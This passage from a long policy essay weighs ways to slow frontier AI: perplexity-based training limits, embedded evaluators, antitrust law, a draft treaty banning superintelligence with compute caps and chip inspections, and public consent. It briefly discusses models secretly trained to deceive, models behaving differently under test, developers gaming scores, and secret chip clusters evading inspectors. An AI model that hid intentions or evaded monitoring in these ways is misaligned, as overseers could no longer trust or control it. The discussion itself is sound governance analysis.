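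### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

Pachocki himself listed the main problems with his measure, and Mint's *Explained* reproduces the list. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest score that a perfect predictor could reach.

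The first problem is the easiest to solve. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models get lower scores per token and would seem closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 200 (the sum in the formula before dividing by N). If one company splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 300, the first model scores 0.80, while the second scores 0.67 and appears to have passed OpenAI's window already. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte.

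Several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment is not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim objects that a rival then has to explain why the rule needs changing before it is fair. Even with the adjustment, companies would need a common test. OpenAI's own code would be a poor one, because a model could predict it badly and still know a great deal about viruses. An independent body could keep a secret sample of code, scientific papers and ordinary prose, and test every company's base model on it.

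The gap after pretraining is much more serious. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering, which makes them far more capable but does not lower the base model's log-perplexity. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set somewhat below GPT-4's score in 2023 could therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a second limit on later training, but he did not say what it should measure.

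It is hard to choose a number for the limit because the floor, the best possible score, is unknown. Suppose the floor on OpenAI's test is 0.40. A model that scores 0.76 then has 0.36 of avoidable error, and improving to 0.70 removes a sixth of it. If the floor is 0.66, the same improvement removes 60% of the avoidable error. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would become less cautious over time.

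Companies could also manipulate the score. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could probably make a model's log-perplexity worse easily while barely harming the abilities that matter. For instance, it could train the model without the kind of code the test contains. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a known test, but he thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. A secret and varied test would help, since a developer that doesn't know which text to predict badly would have to weaken the model in general.

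### A limit without a figure

Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date for one. He expects new capabilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he did not say that developers should stop before it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the proposal also lacks a milestone, a way to measure it and a person to verify it.

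The most important of these omissions is the milestone. Developers have to be able to show that they have reached it, but a better monitor is hard to verify for the same reason a well-behaved model is, because misconduct may have gone undetected when none is reported. An independent team could test the monitor by training models with hidden bad intentions and requiring it to find, say, 99% of them. Passing this test would not show whether the monitor could catch a model that had developed such intentions by itself. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, the first limit would either last indefinitely or end when the companies lost patience.

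He also thinks restricting the most capable models is the wrong way to slow down. While companies wait at the limit, their researchers keep finding better methods, so the eventual jump in capability could be larger, and a rival that stole those methods could use them at once. He would rather cap the computing power available for AI research, or require a delay before companies deploy a new model. A computing cap would have the advantage of slowing the search for better methods as well as the training runs, but it would need regular tightening as efficiency improved. Davidmanheim would start by halting all training until there are agreed rules.

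Any pause is worthwhile only if people use the time to reduce the danger. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and is not fixed or random. The case for a common limit rests on that claim. If six months of work on monitoring would halve the chance of losing control, the delay is very valuable, but if the chance would stay the same, the limit only postpones the risk.

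### How other companies replied

Altman called Pachocki's post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and said that discussing perplexity could help companies set the standards they had promised under the White House Accord. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs.

Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was unusually direct because Microsoft splits text the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Suleyman acknowledged that this was a special case and that other companies might need to report bits per byte. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.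 That is true, but a limit on general ability does not depend on accuracy, because an unreliable model can still be dangerous.

Anthropic had particular reasons to stay silent. After its share listing, it was in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December, and investors might ask why its listing documents had left out a figure it now considered important. thezvi thinks this could make it very difficult for the company to publish its scores before then, but criticises it for preferring capability tests without naming a concrete alternative. Even figures that cannot be compared between companies would be useful, because each company's trend would show whether its progress had accelerated.

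OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy by publishing, which is better evidence of good faith than a statement of support. It did not promise to stop at any score while waiting for the others.

### Who would notice a violation

A company that had promised to stay above 0.70 could secretly train a better base model, or report a score from an earlier version. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan are the most promising way to detect this. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that evaluators such as METR would have continuous access to a company's internal systems and training processes. They could watch the score fall during a training run and measure the computing power it uses. They could also report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training.

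Evaluators can report a violation, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks only its reputation. Suppose secretly crossing the limit is worth $10 billion to a company, and evaluators would catch nine violations in ten. A fine would have to exceed about $11 billion for the company to expect to lose by cheating. No agreement among the developers provides for anything close to such a fine, and rivals who discovered a violation would be more likely to abandon the limit themselves than to collect a fine.

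The evaluators' independence matters as much as their access. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and it alleges funding and family connections between METR and Anthropic's leadership. Such connections do not show that any finding was biased, but Accenture has the same reason to please its client as the auditors under the White House Accord. Evaluators who share a company's outlook may also share its blind spots, which would make their second opinion less useful. Paying evaluators from a common fund would reduce their incentive to please the company they evaluate.

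Some developers may also refuse to join. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a cap on perplexity. A fixed limit restricts the leader most, because its competitors can keep improving until they reach it. If OpenAI stopped at 0.75, Microsoft could still improve from 0.819, and so could a company that had never signed. The American Conservative expects the reverse, that Amodei's plan would protect large companies by imposing burdens that newcomers could not afford. Both effects are possible, because a ceiling on ability lets smaller companies catch up while expensive inspections hold them back. Requiring inspections only of companies close to the ceiling would avoid most of the burden on smaller ones.

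### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement between developers. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The firm says existing exceptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection. That act mainly helps companies that want to do research together, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to do less research.

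A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence and said the association had to take its argument about the dangers of competition to Congress. Developers could try to distinguish their case by showing that a limit applies only to a stated danger and ends when they meet a milestone. But the more an agreement slows the companies' products, the more it resembles what the Sherman Act prohibits. Subscribers have already sued four developers for allegedly coordinating a slowdown.

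The legal risk varies by measure. A company that voluntarily publishes its own scores or invites evaluators in has made no agreement with a rival. A common method of measuring perplexity is probably defensible as a technical standard. A joint promise not to train beyond 0.70 carries the most legal risk, and it is also the measure that would slow development. Holland & Knight therefore considers government involvement important and raises the possibility of a new legal exemption. Congress could limit the exemption to a published limit under public supervision and exclude any discussion of prices or customers.

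Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to slow the pace, because it also covers those that will not cooperate. Legislation would solve both the enforcement and competition law problems, and his November essay sets out principles for it. But it would need the support of a government whose president, according to Alberto, had said no to a slowdown.

### People with no seat at the table

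Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was ahead in the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market worth more than $30 trillion, so it could benefit from a slower race. That is a reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, but it doesn't justify dismissing the proposal, which would also have downsides for the company.

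A common limit corrects the mistakes of one unusually optimistic company, but not a judgement that all the companies share, such as how much risk to other people is acceptable in return for a better product. If the five developers in the earlier example voted unanimously to continue, people who would bear the harm without sharing the profits would have had no vote. Employees and embedded evaluators can raise those people's interests, but nobody outside the companies chose either group as representatives.

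Richard Jeffrey's division of labour between scientists and decision-makers would suit Pachocki's proposal. Engineers could say how to measure log-perplexity and whether a new monitor works, and a legislature or public regulator could decide how much uncertainty to tolerate before developers cross the next limit. The White House Accord, the forum Altman had in mind, includes only one elected government, the American one, though people in other countries would face the same danger.

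## States decide by treaty: prohibition until safety is shown

A treaty could bind developers in many countries at once, which neither Congress nor a Californian court can do. The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including AI researchers and public figures. The statement is a few lines long and leaves open who would impose the ban, how it would be enforced and who would decide whether the two conditions are met.

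### What would end the ban

Scientists would have to reach their consensus before anyone had built a superintelligence, because the ban covers development as well as sale. They could not test the finished system, so their evidence would have to come from weaker models and from theories of how training shapes a model's behaviour.

The condition is probably impossible to meet if "safely" means that somebody has proved the system will never do serious harm, but scientists often agree that something is safe without proof. Doctors agree that a vaccine is safe after trials on thousands of people and years of use by millions more. Nobody can collect such a record for a superintelligence in advance, so the nearest substitute is a record for the methods used to build it. Suppose researchers predicted for many years how each new model would behave, including models that other teams had secretly trained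 to deceive, and were almost always right. Most experts might then trust the same methods for the next model, although nobody had verified it. They would still be betting that a superintelligence did not differ from earlier models in a way that made the methods fail.

A consensus requirement also has to define who counts as an expert, how many experts must agree, and what they must agree on. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. At most 62% could therefore have put the chance below 1%, which is far from consensus if nine in ten experts had to do so. Choosing the experts is also contentious, because many AI researchers work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, and others have built their careers on warning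 about the danger.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could report on how far experts agree. Its first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). However, the panel's mandate excludes military AI, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments would have to decide whether the agreement it described was sufficient.

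The second condition, "strong public buy-in", does not specify which public has to agree. Superintelligence built in California or Beijing would affect people everywhere, but the phrase could mean a majority in one country, in every country or in the world as a whole. Surveys, referendums and citizens' assemblies could also give different answers. Because the statement requires both conditions, neither scientists nor the public could end the ban alone.

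### The draft agreement of November 2025

A month after the statement, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that shows what such a ban might involve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

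The draft limits how many calculations a developer may use to train a new model:

- Above 10^24 calculations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval, and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10^22, a developer needs no approval.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and exceeding the EU's threshold only brings extra duties. Some models that were already freely available in 2025 took more computation to train than the limit allows. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under the draft, people could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high could be disastrous.

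Like the EU's threshold, a limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. By one estimate, the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^24 calculations by using fewer than 10^22, and would no longer need approval. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or help people evade inspection. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

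Countries outside the agreement could not get AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, or a member broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions. It could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The draft does not define those means precisely, but it compares them with past interventions to stop states from getting forbidden weapons, so they could include force.

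The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer "catastrophically dangerous". Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting them: a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that their methods worked, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are more specific than those in the Statement on Superintelligence, and they require evidence about the research field, which can exist before a superintelligence does. But Scher and colleagues don't specify how much evidence would be enough, and they expect that the wait could last for decades.

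### Inspecting chips and people

Most of the decisions discussed so far depend on somebody judging a particular model. The draft agreement largely avoids this. Inspectors would check whether somebody has trained a model that is too large or used a forbidden method, and would not have to find out whether the model is dangerous. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but that would not help it hide a warehouse full of chips. Verification would depend on counting physical objects and checking what people do with them, as in nuclear arms control.

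Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are easier to track than most goods. The draft would allow no more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or equivalent chips, to be kept together outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the necessary verification does not work yet, and their account suggests that the main verification tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

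| What inspectors have to find out | Main methods | Feasibility today |
|---|---|---|
| Where new chips go | Tracking chips from the few factories that make them | Good while production stays concentrated |
| Where existing chips are | Mandatory reports, intelligence, records of power use, surprise inspections | Partial, because owners can hide chips |
| What chips in a known building are doing | Inspectors on site and, later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips | Needs physical access, since remote methods are at an early stage |
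| Whether researchers are using forbidden ideas | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Weakest, because an idea leaves few physical traces |

An H100 can do about 10^15 useful calculations a second in training. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 calculations, so the limit on unmonitored chips is a serious obstacle to an illegal run. But they would reach 10^22 in about a week. A small laboratory could therefore exceed the lower limit without having to let inspectors in, and the treaty would rely on the laboratory to ask for approval.

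A secret cluster of 400 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 calculations in about a month. It would draw roughly half a megawatt, including cooling, which is no more than many industrial buildings use, so inspectors probably couldn't find it from records of power use. They are much more likely to notice a project on the scale of today's frontier models. Better algorithms would make detection harder by letting a smaller cluster do the same work, so controlling research is very important, even though it is the weakest part of the system. According to Scher and colleagues, only a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them, though it would be harder to establish whether they were telling the truth.

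A year ago, Scher and colleagues judged that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and warned that delay could undermine it. Their draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep using. They write that if a model can do catastrophic harm in use, or can substantially automate AI research, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive inspection. Since then, OpenAI has classified a model as Critical in cybersecurity, and Amodei has argued that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. Inspectors under a treaty negotiated now might therefore have to check what people do with finished models, which would bring back some of the difficulties with testing models.

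### Weak and strong precaution

Many supporters of a ban rely on some form of the precautionary principle, a guide to acting when an activity might cause serious harm but the evidence is incomplete. Governments adopted a weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This form does not require a government to choose a ban over, say, compulsory testing.

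The strong form of the precautionary principle prohibits a risky activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence applies this rule to the development of superintelligence.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option. A regulator that keeps a medicine off the market until nobody doubts its safety protects people from side effects but leaves patients to die of the disease. If every risky action has to wait for proof of safety, the regulator can neither approve the medicine nor withhold it. Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others, often favouring whatever they are used to.

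His objection applies to a ban on superintelligence. Such an AI might cure diseases or help prevent other catastrophes, so people could die as a result of a ban. A ban might also push the work into secret military laboratories, or require surveillance that a government could abuse. Nobody can prove that these harms will not happen. Under the strong principle, states may then neither allow nor prohibit superintelligence, and leaving the matter to the companies is no safer.

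One response is to reserve the strong precautionary principle for irreversible catastrophes, because a government can lift a mistaken ban but extinction is permanent. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against such catastrophes. However, a ban can also do irreversible harm. People could die waiting for a cure that it delays, and a world government that used the ban to make itself permanent might be impossible to remove.

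The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed narrower conditions in 2006, based on John Rawls's work on decisions under uncertainty. He would choose the option with the least bad worst case only if nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that caution guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. The first and third conditions fit superintelligence fairly well. Supporters and opponents of a ban are likely to disagree about the second. A healthy person in a rich country may be content with the AI that already exists, but someone with an incurable disease may have a great deal to gain from better AI.

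A second solution is to require proportionality. In 2000 the European Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and be open to review as evidence arrives. The draft agreement is easier to defend by this standard than a ban on all AI, since people could keep using existing models. Its supporters would still have to show that a milder measure, such as licensing, would not be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that it would not, because regulators, like developers, do not know how to align a superintelligence. That is a good reason not to license one now, but a weaker reason to forbid every training run above 10^24 calculations, since companies have already sold many larger models without a catastrophe.

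### What a delay could cost

The size of the forgone benefits matters under either reply to Sunstein. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. In a population of 8.2 billion, a delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives in expectation. On these figures, each percentage point would justify a ban of almost 14 years.

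If the AI could prevent half of all deaths, each point would justify less than three years of delay. If people also count the generations who would never be born after an extinction, a far longer delay becomes reasonable. The result depends most on whether the delay reduces the risk at all. If ten years of research left the risk unchanged, the ban would, on the first assumption, lead to 60 million preventable deaths and save nobody. The draft's long time scale is therefore a reason to fund alignment research heavily during a ban and to check regularly whether it is making progress.

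### Whether states already have a duty to act

A new treaty may not be the only source of legal obligation. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. They are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and their argument has four steps:

1. Experts do not agree on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but they generally accept that it is not zero.
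2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment. Where the harm could be irreversible, uncertainty does not excuse delay.
3. Under the human right to life, states have to protect people from threats to their lives as well as refrain from killing them.
4. Together, these rules oblige states to take preventive action against the risk of extinction from AI.

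The second step is the most open to challenge. International courts have referred to precaution when interpreting treaties but have been reluctant to declare it a binding general principle, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal content is disputed. The first step would also apply to many other technologies, since their chance of causing a catastrophe is above zero. A court would have to require some minimum of evidence, as the German Constitutional Court did when a complainant asked it to stop the Large Hadron Collider.

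The third step has firmer support. The committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the right to life, says states should act against foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. However, these duties are hardest to enforce against the two countries that matter most, because China has signed the covenant without ratifying it and the United States has long maintained that it does not owe them to people abroad.

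Even if a court accepted all four steps, it would have established a duty to regulate, not to prohibit. A government could reply that audits and incident reports were enough to meet it. The duty would be more useful against a state that did nothing, or that blocked others' attempts to regulate. Druzin and colleagues point out that the first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, does not specifically address extinction.

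### Defection, control and unequal access

A ban that binds only careful states gives the others time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let everyone else continue, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The agreement they propose therefore aims to cover the whole world.

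The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, built nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, a former member. The world has survived those four failures, but a single failure might defeat a superintelligence ban. Even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over the decades planned for in the draft. If a secret project had a 1% chance of success each year, the chance of at least one success in 30 years would be 26%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 3%.

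Leaders' temptation to cheat depends on what they believe about the technology. A state that secretly builds a nuclear weapon can control it, but it may not be able to control a superintelligence. If its leaders thought a superintelligence would probably kill them too, they would have little reason to build one. But if they thought their own scientists could control it, they would expect an enormous advantage over every rival, and no likely sanction would outweigh that. The stability of the ban therefore depends partly on agreement about a danger that nobody can measure. Joint warnings from scientists of several countries might strengthen the ban more than many additional inspectors would.

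A country could also break the agreement openly. The draft leaves most chips intact so that people can keep using current AI, which means a state could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Scher and colleagues note that destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries a decade or more to respond, but at a much higher cost. They chose the more permissive version and rely on good monitoring and a willingness to intervene.

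That willingness to intervene is also what smaller countries have most reason to fear. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the agreement's governing council. If each had a veto, either could keep the ban in place for ever. They could also agree to lift it on terms that suited them, such as running the approved superintelligence project themselves. Five nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five still have nuclear weapons.

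Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the monitoring, but they think the present course is more dangerous, because a private company could build an aligned superintelligence that left one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument against an unregulated race, but it does not show that two governments should hold the power instead, or that they would give it up. A wider council, with members from countries that have no AI industry, would be a better safeguard, though it would slow decisions. An expiry date would also help, but it would reverse the burden of proof, because the ban would end unless its supporters won the argument for renewing it.

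The ban would also preserve some existing inequalities. American and Chinese companies could keep models that took more than 10^24 calculations to train, while a newcomer in Brazil or Nigeria could not train an equivalent. The newcomer could still download models with published weights, such as DeepSeek-R1. The draft also offers members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. For a country that relies on foreign models, the value of that offer would depend on price, language and whether the supplier could cut off access during a dispute. Without a ban, such countries would face the risk from superintelligence with no guarantee of benefiting from it.

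### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China, which would have to lead such a treaty, have begun to talk about AI, but not about prohibiting anything. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue. The last one had taken place two years earlier (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The two sides had held their first session by 24 September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

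At a summit in Washington that week, the presidents named their dialogue the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Its purpose is modest, to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI development should always remain under human control.

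On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). If they did, each would learn what the other considers dangerous, which they would need to know to agree on limits later. But the exchange would not oblige either government to stop a model that failed the tests.

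Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military actions without human involvement. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published remarks were more general, calling for cooperation against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with inspectors, because an officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is technically involved. Trump said that he and Xi had also agreed that minimal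 safeguards were a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

Competition over chips is making a treaty harder to verify. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and Beijing objected. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China succeeds, inspectors will have to count the chips made by two separate industries, one built partly to escape foreign control.

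Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and act on the results. The United States has made a poor start, since its testing centre has lost staff and been subject to a stop-work order. The two armed forces are somewhat further along. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

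Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and openness. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods would fit that first stage. The two governments have not announced any of the later measures, such as counting chips, admitting inspectors or limiting training. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

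## The public decides: consent, referendums and citizens' assemblies

The presidents of the United States and China govern about a fifth of the world's people, and neither has asked them whether anyone should build a superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its proposed ban on developing one until the public strongly supported lifting it. Some philosophers and political theorists go further and think that people exposed to a grave danger should help decide whether to accept it. Anyone who agrees still has to explain how billions of people could take part in that decision.

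### Why people exposed to a danger should have a say

A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that is sure to help, but a driver doesn't need the consent of every pedestrian. In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a test that fits both cases. He argued that people have a right not to be put in danger by others, and that this right may be overridden only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Traffic roughly passes, because most pedestrians also benefit from cars, buses and ambulances. A frontier model passes less easily, because the developer's shareholders receive the profits, while a farmer who has never used a chatbot shares the danger if the model helps someone start an epidemic. AI might also bring the farmer better crops or medicines, but nobody has committed to providing them.

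One could instead let companies take risks and make them compensate anyone they harm, an idea Robert Nozick explored in 1974. Compensation works if an AI damages a computer network, but not if it causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or claim it.

Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as people, needs the public's permission, which they call a "democratic greenlight". Their reason is that the people are sovereign in a democracy, and AGI could transform the economy, politics and culture. Guardrails are different because they limit how companies build AGI but assume that somebody will build it. Lazar and Pascal point out that societies can decline a technology, as they have with human cloning.

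Lazar and Pascal argue that even if developers made AGI safe and controllable, people would be tempted to let it run public agencies, and then choose society's priorities, until little was left of democracy. If they are right, a perfect proof of safety would not replace the public's consent.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. A model that could help to cause an epidemic meets all three conditions, unlike a new photo filter. These conditions give a better reason for treating some AI decisions differently than the claim that it is "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue AGI alone. Nobody voted on the smartphone or the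 World Wide Web either, and democracies usually let people invent things first and legislate later.

### What consent can mean for billions of people

Consent cannot mean that everyone agrees. If only one person in a million refused, about 8,200 people worldwide could each stop a project. Someone with an incurable disease could also veto a delay. Hansson himself concluded that society cannot give each person a veto over risks it takes collectively.

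Majority rule avoids the deadlock but lets most people impose a danger on the rest. If 60% vote to allow a risky system, the other 40% are exposed to it anyway, and they may be the ones with least to gain. Democracies restrict this power in other areas. A majority may raise everyone's taxes but may not order doctors to test a drug on people who refuse. Requiring a two-thirds vote to permit a risky system would protect the minority better, but it would also let just over a third of voters keep a useful system from everyone else. Somebody has to choose which side needs the larger majority, much as somebody has to choose which side bears the burden of proof.

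Even a unanimous American vote would represent only about 4% of the people exposed to an American model, because the rest live in other countries. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but many governments do not hold free elections, and nobody has the authority to organise it. Future people cannot vote. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations and can make recommendations but cannot block a decision. Such a representative has to guess what future people would want, presumably both a chance to exist and the cures that earlier generations could have left them.

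A more realistic demand is that the people affected can influence the decision through a fair procedure that protects those who lose. This leaves open which procedure to use, and the main options differ greatly in how much information and power they give people.

| Instrument | Who takes part | What they learn first | Power they usually hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people | Little beyond the question | None |
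| Referendum | Every eligible voter who turns out | Whatever campaigns and news media tell them | Often binding, depending on national law |
| Citizens' assembly | Typically a few dozen to about 150 volunteers drawn by lot | Days of briefings and discussion | Advice to a government or another organiser |
| Online deliberation | From hundreds to many thousands | Anything from a short text to moderated discussion | Advice to the organiser |

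### What the polls show

Several organizations have polled Americans about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed U.S. adults. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 adults. Common Dreams reported a poll about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The newest figures on whether Americans think AI is developing too fast come from an AP-NORC poll in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

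| What the poll offered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% | Los Angeles Times |
| "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% in favour | Future of Life Institute |
| An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour | Future of Life Institute |
| A pause until guardrails exist, and a complete ban on superintelligence | More than two thirds in favour | Common Dreams |
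| Safe deployment, an outright ban or no restrictions | A majority for safe deployment | AI Policy Institute |
| Stopping AI completely | Very few in favour | CBS News |

The second and third results come from the same respondents and add up to 137%, so at least 37% supported both slow development and an immediate pause. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but the figures do not show which they would choose if they could have only one. When the AI Policy Institute gave voters a choice between a ban, safe deployment and no restrictions, most chose safe deployment.

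The phrases also contain assumptions. "Safe deployment" suggests that somebody knows how to deploy the system safely. People can easily agree to a pause "until proven safe" if they expect the proof within a few years. Fewer would probably support the pause if they were told it might last thirty years and delay new medicines.

Polls also differ on the argument about China. In a 2023 poll described in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The pollsters worded the argument that America should build it before China in five ways, and most respondents rejected every version. In the 2026 CBS poll, most people agreed that the United States has to develop AI faster than China. Opinion may have changed in three years, or people asked about "AI" may think of something less frightening than superintelligence.

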